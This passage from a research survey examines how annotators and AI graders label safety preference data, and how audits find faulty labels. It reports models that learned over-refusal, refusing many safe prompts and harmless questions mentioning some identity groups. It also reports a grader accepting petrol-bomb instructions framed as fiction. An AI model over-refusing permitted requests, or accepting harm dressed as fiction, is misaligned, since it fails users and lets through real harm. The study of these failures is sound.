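Here $c_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present, $w_j$ is the weight this annotator seems to give it, and $b$ is a starting value. When GPT-4o itself was the grader, the model of its labels had weights of 1.33 for "weaponry" and 0.27 for "instruction". If $b$ were −1.5 (an invented value), a text that mentioned only weaponry would have a 46% chance of being unsafe, so the model would label it safe. Adding instructions would raise the chance to 53% and change the label to unsafe.

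The other option is a list of rules, any one of which is enough to make a text unsafe. Each rule requires the text to contain one or more concepts. One rule for Qwen3-4B, a smaller AI grader, marks as unsafe any text that mentions methods of taking drugs, and it covers 23.6% of the texts. The closest rule for GPT-4o requires the text to mention substances as well, and covers 15.9%. To compare two annotators, the researchers list the concepts or rules that appear in one annotator's model but not in the other's.

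In both versions a text is safe by default, and concepts can only count against it. The researchers chose this design to avoid absurd rules such as "safe if it mentions food", but it also means that no concept can make a text safer. The warm reply and the curt refusal both decline the request, and the warm reply also contains kindness and a follow-up question, so the model has to rate it at least as unsafe as the refusal. The model could not represent an annotator who applied the fictional policy correctly unless somebody added a concept such as "dismissive" that counted against the refusal.

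The researchers also wanted the concepts to record what a text contains, leaving all interpretation to the annotator. Many of the concepts do this, but the list also includes "harm", "unacceptability" and "offensive content", which require interpretation. On WildGuardMix, "offensive content" has the largest weight for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B. This is not very informative unless we also know what each model treats as offensive.

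### How well the models passed their checks

The researchers tested the method on five AI graders before applying it to people. The regression matched 73–82% of the graders' labels on new texts about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, and 74–79% on WildGuardMix. It matched 90% of the labels from BeaverTails' human annotators and 76% of WildGuardMix's original labels.

When many texts are safe, overall accuracy can be high even if the rules miss many unsafe ones. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists caught only 48–62% of the responses that the AI graders had labelled unsafe. Comparing these rules with a written policy would therefore leave out a large part of what the graders labelled unsafe.

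In another check, the researchers introduced a known difference between two runs and tried to recover it. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in the other. As expected, the model for the first run relied on drug concepts and the model for the second relied on weapon concepts. This was an easy test, because the rules concerned whole topics that the concept list already covered. Developers would more often be looking for a subtler rule, such as a grader accepting a refusal only if it includes an apology.

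The researchers also tested whether the concepts in a model affect a grader's verdict. They took responses that a grader had called unsafe, had GPT-4o edit them until the fitted model's verdict should change, and then returned them to the grader. In most cases the grader's new verdict matched the model's. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, since editing a concept that merely accompanied the real cause would often leave the grader's verdict unchanged. But some edits were so drastic that they would change almost anyone's verdict, such as one that turned advice on posting a bomb into advice on posting a gift. Another edit left instructions for making a petrol bomb intact and added a note calling them fictional, and GPT-4o then labelled the response safe. The researchers count this as a failure by the editor, but it also shows that the grader's judgement relies on a shortcut feature.

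### What the DICES annotators objected to

For the human annotators in DICES, the researchers drew up a new list of 54 concepts, including some that describe what the user and the chatbot do, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted rules to each annotator's labels on the 350 conversations and to gold labels from safety experts. They then looked for rules that fitted an annotator's labels but not the experts'.

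Some people labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Their task was to judge the response, so they seem to have judged the wrong thing. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked follow-up questions about harmful topics, which can encourage a user to continue. The experts considered these responses safe.

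An objection of this kind could easily reverse a preference. The warm reply asks whether the user is safe right now, so an annotator who treats questions about dangerous subjects as unsafe would choose the curt refusal.

The researchers don't report how many people had each of these habits, so the findings don't show how common they are. They also don't report how well the DICES rules predict labels on new conversations. With 54 concepts, there are 1,431 possible rules that combine two concepts and 24,804 that combine three, but only 350 conversations to test them against, so some rules will fit a person's labels by luck. A developer could check a suspicious rule by reading the conversations it covers, which is quick when there are only a few.

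The researchers use these patterns to separate three sources of disagreement. An *operational failure* occurs when annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. *Policy ambiguity* occurs when the wording leaves room for interpretation. *Value pluralism* occurs when annotators hold different views about what is harmful. Each source needs a different remedy, but a majority vote treats all three alike. The last column below lists ways a developer could check each diagnosis by returning to the annotator.

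| Source | Example | Remedy | What would support the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | She judges the user's message | Better training and quality control | She changes her label when reminded what to judge |
| Policy ambiguity | She cannot tell whether deflection is an adequate response | Clearer wording | She changes her label once the policy's writers settle the point |
| Value pluralism | She thinks a chatbot should never humour false beliefs | Deliberation about whose view should count | She understands the ruling and still objects |

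Labels alone often fit more than one row. An annotator may mark a friendly reply to a hateful user as unsafe because she is rating the user, or because she thinks friendliness endorses what he wrote. In the second case she has understood the task. The researchers point out that ambiguity and pluralism are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague policy usually means choosing between values. They cite a principle that asks for outputs to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which nobody can make precise without deciding whose understanding of brotherhood to adopt.

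Deflection illustrates the difficulty. The researchers say that the objections to it were reasonable. If the policy's writers never considered deflection, there is no intended judgement, and labelling it "unsafe" can't be a mistake under the policy. Once the writers decide that deflection is acceptable, an annotator who still labels it "unsafe" is either making an error or protesting against the policy.

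To look for value pluralism, the researchers took the majority label within each demographic group and compared the rules that the groups' labels followed. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and ringed by ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. Another rule separated college-educated people from those with less education, and it applied to a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough.

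These cases are weak evidence that the groups hold different values, because two randomly chosen groups would also reach different majorities on some close calls, and the researchers don't report that comparison. They did check whether each group's distinctive rules applied to the conversations it labelled differently from another group. For white raters the rules often didn't, because they were only different ways of describing conversations on which both groups agreed. Rater traits also explained very little of the variation in PluriHarms, which is another reason not to treat a group's rule as a description of its members. The researchers make no causal claim about identity, and they acknowledge that their models identify what annotators disagree about, but not why.

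### Features that separate two responses

A label on a preference pair depends on how the responses differ, so the features of each response alone are of limited use. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from a few active features. Their networks have 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

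The features start out as unlabelled numbers. To name a feature, the researchers have a language model read five pairs in which the feature is strong and describe what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies that description to pairs it hasn't seen, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate significantly with the feature. They then use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects a response's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length between the two responses constant.

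This procedure separates what a dataset could reveal from what its annotators preferred. If both responses in every pair are equally warm, the labels contain no information about warmth, however strongly annotators care about it. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs *measurable preferences* and those that predict the label *expressed preferences*. A developer can check the measurable preferences before paying for any labels. If the written policy requires care towards distressed users and no feature resembling care varies within the pairs, the developer needs different responses.

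The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Several of the features concern refusals or evasive answers:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
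| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Contains no sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points | 9% |

LMArena is a public website where people compare replies from different models. Its users voted against refusals more strongly than against any other feature the researchers found there, while Anthropic's annotators preferred responses that deflected unethical requests. Developers commonly combine the two datasets, so they may be training on contradictory rules. Neither group is necessarily wrong, since LMArena's voters weren't applying a developer's safety policy and their votes are evidence of what they like.

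The refusal figure is also hard to interpret because the features come from the responses alone. Movva and colleagues left out the prompt because adding it did not improve predictions, but in safety cases the prompt can decide which response is right. The feature "refuses the user's request" covers both over-refusals, such as refusing to explain how to kill a weed, and correct refusals, such as refusing to explain how to poison a neighbour. The 31-point penalty could therefore include many votes that a written policy would support. However, Movva and colleagues report that the votes against refusals often favoured toxic content, so some of them clearly conflict with ordinary safety rules.

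They then relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data. Training on the corrected data improved the safety result on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 37% without lowering overall performance. This shows that the labels they found using the feature mattered. However, the method only identified what voters preferred, and the researchers judged those votes wrong by their own standard of safety.

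The features are a useful but incomplete account of the labels. Movva and colleagues used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the features predict the labels. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained in the usual way, so they capture roughly two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The cases they miss could include the rare but serious ones that a safety policy is mainly about.

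### Writing the rule as principles

A developer might prefer a recovered rule that reads like a written policy. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to produce one. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to a list of written principles. Findeis and colleagues reverse this and search for the list that best reproduces existing labels:

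$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a language model $M$ gives when it follows the principles $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match.

To begin the search, the researchers give a language model each pair with its label and prompt it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often the principle gives the right label, the wrong label or no answer. They rank the principles by right answers minus wrong ones and keep the top $n$.

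This ranking favours broad principles. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, "choose the longer response" applies to 100 and predicts the label correctly in 65 of them, for a score of 30. "Choose the response that offers support to a distressed user" applies to 25 and is always correct, but scores only 25. By default, the method also discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data. If distressed users appear in 2% of the pairs, a rule about them won't reach the final list, even if annotators always follow it. A developer who compared the list with the written policy might wrongly conclude that annotators had ignored the clause about distress.

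Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 general-purpose pairs with four human labels each. With the recovered principles, GPT-4o reproduced the majority labels about as well as it did when asked only to choose the best output. This result is hard to interpret because a grader whose default choices already match the annotators' will agree with them whatever principles it receives.

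To deal with this, the researchers reversed every label and ran the method again. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With principles recovered from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on 65 new pairs. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for recovering the principles and another 324 for testing them, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles must therefore contain information about the labels. The same control would be valuable for safety data, since current AI graders have learned ordinary safety norms and could reproduce sensible labels without the principles.

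Findeis and colleagues call their lists a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. Two quite different lists may reproduce the labels equally well, and a grader applying either list also has to interpret it. Two graders could read "prefer the more responsible answer" in opposite ways when judging the curt refusal.

### Letting people correct the inference

Unlike the methods described so far, the one in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) returns to the person who made the choice. It turns a preference model's inferences into sentences that people can edit. The paper illustrates the underlying difficulty with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. She probably likes small classes, but the choice fits equally well with a preference for universities early in the alphabet. People dismiss the second explanation without thinking, but nothing in a standard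 preference model rules it out.

Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas. They find the embedding direction for each dimension. After a person makes a choice, the system shows her what it would infer about her along the dimensions where the options differ most. She can keep or remove each inference or, in another version, change its strength.

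Her corrections enter the calculation as a starting estimate $\bar\theta$ of how much she cares about each dimension. The model then finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_t \ln \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\,u_t^\top\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, where $y_t$ is 1 if she chose the first option in trial $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_t$ records how the options differ along each dimension. The second term keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards what she said about herself, with a strength set by $\mu$.

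In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's edits improved those predictions further. Neither experiment used safety data, and the method may transfer poorly to preference pairs. The dimensions covered 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language model responses.

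In the case of the distressed user, such a system might tell an annotator that she seems to prefer longer responses and responses that offer support. If she removed the statement about length, the developer would learn that she does not see length as a reason for her choice, which her label could not show. Her self-report could still be inaccurate, since an annotator who chose the longer response out of habit may sincerely deny it. But people may find it easier to recognise a wrong explanation than to write the right one, and the improvement on new choices is evidence that the edits are at least partly accurate.

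### Starting from the principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, work in the opposite direction, starting with a list of principles and measuring how often the labels contradict them. For each pair, $p_c$ is 1 if principle $c$ favours the first response, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. The label $L$ is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second, so $L \times p_c = -1$ means that the annotator chose against the principle.

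The pair then falls into one of three groups. The principles are in *consensus* if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They are in *conflict* if two of them favour different responses, and *indifferent* if none has a preference. When the principles are in consensus, they leave the annotator nothing to decide, and Buyl and colleagues call a label that goes against them arbitrary. The rate of arbitrary labels is

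$$\Pr\big(L \times p_c = -1 \text{ for some } c \ \big|\ \text{consensus}\big)$$

They applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset had a complete list of principles, so they borrowed 21 from another project, Collective Constitutional AI, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "reject cruelty". GPT-4o decided which response each principle favoured. Between 15% and 20% of the pairs produced a conflict.

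| Source of the choices | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% overall preference; 20.0% helpfulness; 14.0% safety |
| Reward models | 21.0–22.9% | 13.1–18.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

GPT-4o's tiny figures mean very little, because GPT-4o also decided what the principles favoured. The human figures measure disagreement with GPT-4o's reading of a borrowed list of principles, which doesn't show that the annotators were wrong. Anthropic's annotators had never seen these principles and had largely used their own ideas of harm.

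Mistakes by GPT-4o would inflate the estimates of human error. Suppose that its consensus favours the wrong response in a fraction $e$ of pairs, that annotators are wrong in a fraction $a$, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The annotators and the consensus disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in $a(1-e) + e(1-a)$ of pairs. The 28.9% disagreement rate for Anthropic's data then implies that annotators are wrong about 24% of the time if $e$ is 10%, and about 15% of the time if $e$ is 20%.

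Some of GPT-4o's readings look doubtful. In one pair, a user remarks that America will always have rich and poor people. GPT-4o judged that the principle "avoid professional advice" favoured a reply asking whether social classes are inevitable over a reply about inequality of opportunity, although neither gives professional advice. One such reading is enough to create a "consensus" if the other 20 principles favour neither reply.

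For conflicts, Buyl and colleagues ask which principle wins. The *supremacy* of principle $c$ over principle $c'$ is the share of their conflicts in which the annotator sides with $c$:

$$\text{PS}_{c > c'} = \Pr\big(L \times p_c = 1 \ \big|\ p_c \times p_{c'} = -1\big)$$

They then give each principle a priority score $w$ so that $\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$ is as close as possible to these shares. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to principles instead of responses. If there were only two principles, and "avoid harm" beat "be helpful" in 150 of 200 conflicts, its supremacy would be 75% and its score would be 1.10 higher.

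In Anthropic's harmlessness data, the principles that scored highest were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech scored near the bottom. No principle won all its conflicts. Buyl and colleagues find the low rank of free speech troubling because it is a fundamental right. But under the principle they used, the AI system should not censor even potentially harmful or offensive content, so annotators looking for harm would naturally choose against it.

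PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness, safety and overall preference, so the researchers could rank the same principles by each label and compare the rankings. The overall ranking ordered 25.6% of the pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking and 32.1% differently from the safety ranking. The researchers infer that annotators put helpfulness ahead of safety in their overall preferences. This is plausible, but the 6.5-point gap is weak evidence for it because each figure has a standard error of about four points.

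A developer would get more use from the formulas by replacing the borrowed principles with clauses from their own written policy and having the policy's writers check a sample of GPT-4o's readings. A label that went against a genuine consensus among the clauses would then probably be an error. If the same two clauses often conflicted, the writers would know they had left that decision to annotators, and could see from the supremacy score how annotators had been making it.

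### A rule that predicts the labels may not be the annotator's rule

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the more caring response is also the longer one 900 times. If an annotator ignores length and always chooses the caring response, the rule "choose the longer response" will still predict the labels with 90% accuracy. The best of the Annotator Policy Models, a rule list fitted to BeaverTails' human labels, reached a similar accuracy of 91%. Only the 100 pairs in which the caring response isn't the longer one can show whether the annotator chose by care or by length. If the caring response were always longer, no analysis of the labels could show this, including one that controls for length, as Movva and colleagues' does.

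Some of the recovered rules almost certainly aren't the ones the graders used. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B include a rule that any text mentioning vaccination is unsafe. It is much more likely that the few texts about vaccination in that dataset contained misinformation than that two AI graders objected to the subject. The rule gives the right answers on these texts, but taken literally it would mean that both graders are biased against the subject, and there is no other evidence of that.

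Movva and colleagues compared their features with annotators' written explanations, which are rarely available. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair, but 33.3% also matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The method clearly finds some of the reasons people give, but a match in a single case is poor evidence, and written reasons can be wrong. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not have caused the annotators' choices. They add that a model can learn from a feature whether or not it caused those choices, so developers still have reason to look for features that merely accompany the chosen response.

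To find out which rule an annotator used, a developer has to give her pairs on which the candidate rules disagree. For the distressed user, the developer could write a warm one-sentence reply and a three-paragraph refusal. An annotator who wants care will choose the short reply, and one who favours length will choose the refusal. One who treats any follow-up question as dangerous will change her answer when the developer removes the question.

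## Expert audits of preference pairs

After working out which rule an annotator follows, a developer still needs to know how often that rule gives the wrong answer, which an audit measures directly. People who know the written policy judge a sample of the pairs again, and the developer compares their verdicts with the existing labels. If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, as in Coyne's extension account, this is the most direct test of whether their labels reflect that judgement.

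### How an audit works

The auditor begins by drawing a sample. A simple random sample gives an overall error rate but may contain few pairs about rare and serious harms. If 2% of the pairs concern self-harm, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, and an estimated error rate of 20% for self-harm pairs will have a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. The auditor can instead group the pairs by type and severity of harm and draw a set number from each group. With 200 self-harm pairs, the margin shrinks to about ±5.5 points.

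She then has to weight each group by its share of the dataset. Suppose experts find errors in 30% of the 200 self-harm pairs and in 10% of 800 others. Pooling all 1,000 gives an error rate of 14%, but self-harm pairs make up only 2% of the dataset, so the rate for the whole dataset is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 10% = 10.4%.

The auditor hides the original labels and shuffles the order of the responses, because an expert who knows that an annotator chose the refusal may look for reasons to agree. Two experts then judge each pair separately against the written policy and note which clause decided their judgement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which surveys how researchers report agreement, gives its highest praise to an audit of this kind. In that audit, four people labelled problems in 812 tasks for web-browsing agents, with one main annotator and one blind verifier for each website, and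 reached a kappa of 0.83. Their labels concerned the quality of the tasks, not safety.

The auditor should calculate agreement before the experts discuss anything. Afterwards, a third expert or the policy's authors can settle the remaining disputes.

Experts also need to say whether each response is acceptable by itself, since a choice between the two can't reveal a pair in which both break the policy. With separate verdicts, each pair has one of five outcomes:

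| Experts' finding | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen response is acceptable | The warm reply, chosen over the curt refusal | Keep the pair |
| Only the rejected response is acceptable | The curt refusal, chosen over the warm reply | Reverse the label |
| Both are acceptable | Two warm replies, one with clearer directions to help | Check which is better, or drop the pair |
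| Neither is acceptable | Two replies that both list a dangerous combination of medicines | Commission an acceptable response |
| The policy doesn't settle it | The warm reply and the curt refusal, under a policy with no clause about distress | Ask the policy's authors to decide |

### How many pairs to check

For a simple random sample of $n$ pairs in which a proportion $p$ has some property, the 95% margin of error is roughly

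$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A rate of 11.8% has a margin of error of about ±1 point if it comes from 4,200 items and about ±4.5 points if it comes from 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. *Paved with True Intents* describes a relabelling project in which students took a median of 57 seconds to read and label a prompt. At that speed, reading 200 items twice would take about six hours and reading 4,200 twice would take about 133 hours, but pairs of responses take longer to read than prompts.

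The formula does not work when experts find no errors. If 1% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, the chance of finding none of them in a sample of 300 is $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 1,600 wrong labels in a dataset of 160,000 pairs.

These margins cover only sampling error, not the auditors' own mistakes, which a larger sample does not reduce. Suppose that 8% of responses are acceptable, and that the auditors recognise 70% of these but wrongly accept 7% of the others. They will report a rate of 0.08 × 70% + 0.92 × 7% ≈ 12%, which is 1.5 times the true rate.

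### The audit of Anthropic's harmlessness data

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough published audit of safety preference pairs, and the researchers believed it was the first outside audit of any preference dataset. It examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which developers had already used to train more than 200 models. The annotators had picked the more harmful of two responses without a definition of harm.

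The researchers read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories. They then took a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations that the dataset marks as the more harmless choice, and sorted these 4,200 by the assistant's behaviour:

| Category | The assistant's response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains what is wrong with the request | 11.8% |
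| Unhelpful | Is harmless only because the model failed: it produces nonsense, repeats the question, doesn't understand or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the dangerous request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame an innocent homeless man for murder. The chosen response asks whether the user has any homeless friends who would be a better choice. The rejected response suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The researchers call this an "illusion of choice" because the dataset presents the chosen response as harmless when it was only less bad than the rejected one.

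The audit measured the quality of the responses that annotators compared, which depended mostly on the early models that wrote them. It doesn't show that 88% of the labels are wrong. Every label could be correct as a comparison, because an annotator who sees a toxic reply next to a nonsensical one should mark the toxic one as more harmful.

The audit also cannot show how many labels are wrong, because the researchers classified only the chosen responses. They infer that annotators chose the harmful ones because the alternatives were worse. That is surely true of many pairs, but in others the annotator may have mistakenly rejected an acceptable response. Such mistakes are unlikely to be rare, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time. An auditor has to judge both responses to tell whether the annotator chose the wrong one or both responses were harmful.

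The categories fit some conversations poorly. When the researchers grouped the annotators' prompts by topic, the groups included theft, drugs, violence, racist language and several others, as well as irrelevant prompts, such as a question about whether time only flows forwards. A correct answer to that question is not a refusal, a failure or a harm. The researchers also sampled at random rather than by topic or severity, so the audit has one figure for everything from insults to violent crime.

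The audit's most serious weakness is that the researchers labelled the conversations themselves and read each one only once. To check their consistency, they labelled a random 400 a second time and got a kappa of 0.50. Given how often they used each category, this corresponds to about 70% agreement, so roughly 120 conversations received two different labels. In one of these, the assistant said it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, which one researcher considered harmful and another acceptable.

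The totals for each category barely changed between the two readings: 184 and 183 unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, 54 and 60 acceptable. The first set adds up to 400 and the second to 413, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Because the totals were so similar, the overall shares are more trustworthy than the label on any one conversation. But two readers can share a bias, and the ±1 point margin on the 11.8% makes it look more certain than it is. The conclusion that acceptable responses were a small minority would hold even if the error were fairly large.

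Chehbouni and colleagues also examined two related datasets. In BeaverTails, whose annotators labelled safety separately, 45% of the preferred responses were harmful by the dataset's own labels. Finding this took no outside audit, which is a strong argument for collecting such labels. They also classified by hand the 58 harmlessness examples in BIG-bench, a public benchmark, and found 62% of the responses acceptable. With so few examples, the margin of error is about ±12 points.

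### What models learned from the audited data

The researchers next trained three small language models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They deliberately used old models that had not gone through extensive safety training, so that any safe behaviour would come from the dataset. Each model was trained on three versions of the data:

- **Helpfulness only**, with 118,263 training pairs.
- **Full**, with 160,800 pairs from both parts of the dataset.
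- **Filtered**, with the 154,076 pairs that remained after the researchers removed every prompt containing one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

They tested the models on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
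|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

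Adding the harmlessness pairs made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Many of these "refusals" were confused replies, which the researchers counted because they detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". For example, when asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data apologised and said it did not understand. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs when trained on the full data, and in 0.1% when trained only on the helpfulness data.

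The refusal rates for unsafe prompts therefore overstate how well the models recognised danger. GPT-2 also improved on a separate test that did not depend on key phrases. When it continued toxic passages from the web 25 times each, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 16% after training on the full data. But this doesn't show that the model understood harm either, since a reply like "I don't understand" is not toxic.

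Refusal rates varied widely between identity terms. The researchers inserted each of the 50 terms into 25 harmless questions about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the time when the question mentioned African Americans and 88% when it mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Because the questions were otherwise identical, the terms must have caused the gap.

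Chehbouni and colleagues trace this to how often each term appears in the two parts of the dataset. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness prompts. The annotators wrote those prompts, so their intuitions about what would provoke a model entered the data before anyone compared two responses. An audit that corrected every label would not remove this imbalance.

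Filtering partly supports this explanation. Removing only about 4% of the pairs lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by more than ten points, and the filtered models refused less often for almost all the identity terms. But filtering also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in every model, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. GPT-2's gap between the two refusal rates went from 27.5 points to 26.0, so the model became more willing to answer in general without getting better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The researchers don't present filtering as a remedy, and they did not train a comparison model with 4% of the pairs removed at random.

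The training method makes it harder to attribute the results to the preferences. The models first trained for one pass through the data to imitate the chosen responses, then for two passes with DPO. If the audited sample is representative, about 19,000 of the imitated responses were failures to understand or answer. The models could have learned to say "I don't understand" entirely from this imitation, and the published results include no model that stopped after that stage. A developer who used only the comparisons might get a different result.

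The findings still cast doubt on the common explanation that models over-refuse because helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had described this tension as a limitation of their data. Chehbouni's team read 100 influential papers that cite this work and found that half mentioned the tension, often as an unavoidable cost of safety. But refusing a harmless question because it contains the word "Hispanic" makes nobody safer, so a model that does this is not trading helpfulness for safety.

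### Whether relative labels are enough

A defender of the dataset could reply that preference training doesn't require good responses, since annotators were asked to compare responses and both the Bradley-Terry model and DPO use only the comparison. If a reward model learns that a vague answer to a criminal is better than a specific one, it may score a firm refusal higher still, even though it has seen few refusals. The training results lend this some support. Only 11.8% of the chosen harmlessness responses were acceptable, yet refusals of unsafe prompts rose from almost zero to between 44% and 63%.

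This reasoning works only if good responses differ from bad ones in the same way that bad ones differ from worse ones. In the detective's case, the chosen response opens with "Are you sure?", while the rejected one adds a second false accusation. The label fits the rule "prefer the response that does less to frame an innocent man", under which a plain refusal would score highest. It fits equally well with "prefer the response that opens with doubt", under which a detailed plan with a doubtful opening could beat a plain refusal. Because the rules differ in how they treat refusals, only a pair that includes a real refusal can distinguish them.

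Failed responses create the same problem on a larger scale. When the alternative is toxic, an annotator is right to prefer a response that misses the point, because it is less harmful. But a reward model trained on thousands of these correct labels is likely to give high scores to responses that misunderstand the question. The distressed user who asks about medicines would then be told that the model doesn't understand the question.

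Developers also use more than the relative labels. When training begins by imitating the chosen responses, as in Chehbouni's experiment, it treats them as good examples. The objection therefore describes the loss function correctly, but not the whole of training. If experts have marked the pairs in which neither response is acceptable, a developer can keep those comparisons and leave their chosen responses out of the imitation stage.

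### Relabelling difficult prompts

An audit identifies faulty labels, but correcting them is worthwhile only if it produces a better model. *Paved with True Intents* reports a small test of whether it does, using WildGuardMix. The labels record whether a user's prompt is harmful, not which of two responses is better, but the same method would apply to preference pairs.

To find prompts whose labels were likely to be unreliable, the researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English data and applied them to the rest. They kept prompts to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. This selected prompts on which the classifiers were undecided, although an appendix describes them as prompts a strong classifier had got wrong. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning the user had disguised the request, for instance as fiction.

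Six university students practised on 30 shared prompts. They then wrote a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to safe or harmful. The students could not see the original labels or one another's answers, and they could flag a prompt as too unclear to judge. The researchers removed about 11% of the annotations, mostly because a student had flagged the prompt as unclear, which left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

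The new labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of the prompts: 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for others (7.0%). The researchers suggest that the automated labelling missed disguised harm more often than people did.

The researchers had selected the hardest prompts, so these figures don't estimate the error rate of WildGuardMix as a whole, and they may not even measure error on those prompts. If the students used the two labels about equally often, their kappa of 0.55 with one another means they agreed roughly 78% of the time and disagreed about 22%. The original labels differed from the students' only a little more often than that. No experts settled disputes and most prompts had no second reading, so the project shows that these labels are unstable but can't establish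 which ones are right.

The training test is useful because it doesn't depend on the new labels being right. The researchers trained the same classifier twice on the same prompts, changing only the labels, and measured its performance on separate test data. The average F1 score rose from 0.800 to 0.811 with the new labels. The students' sentences about users' aims raised it to 0.822.

The improvement from the labels alone is small, and the researchers give no margin of error for it. When they trained another kind of model on ten different samples of generated training examples, its average score had a standard deviation of 0.010, about the size of the improvement. The result is encouraging but could be due to chance. A developer could get a firmer answer by repeating both training runs with several random seeds and comparing the averages.

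### How far experts are a standard

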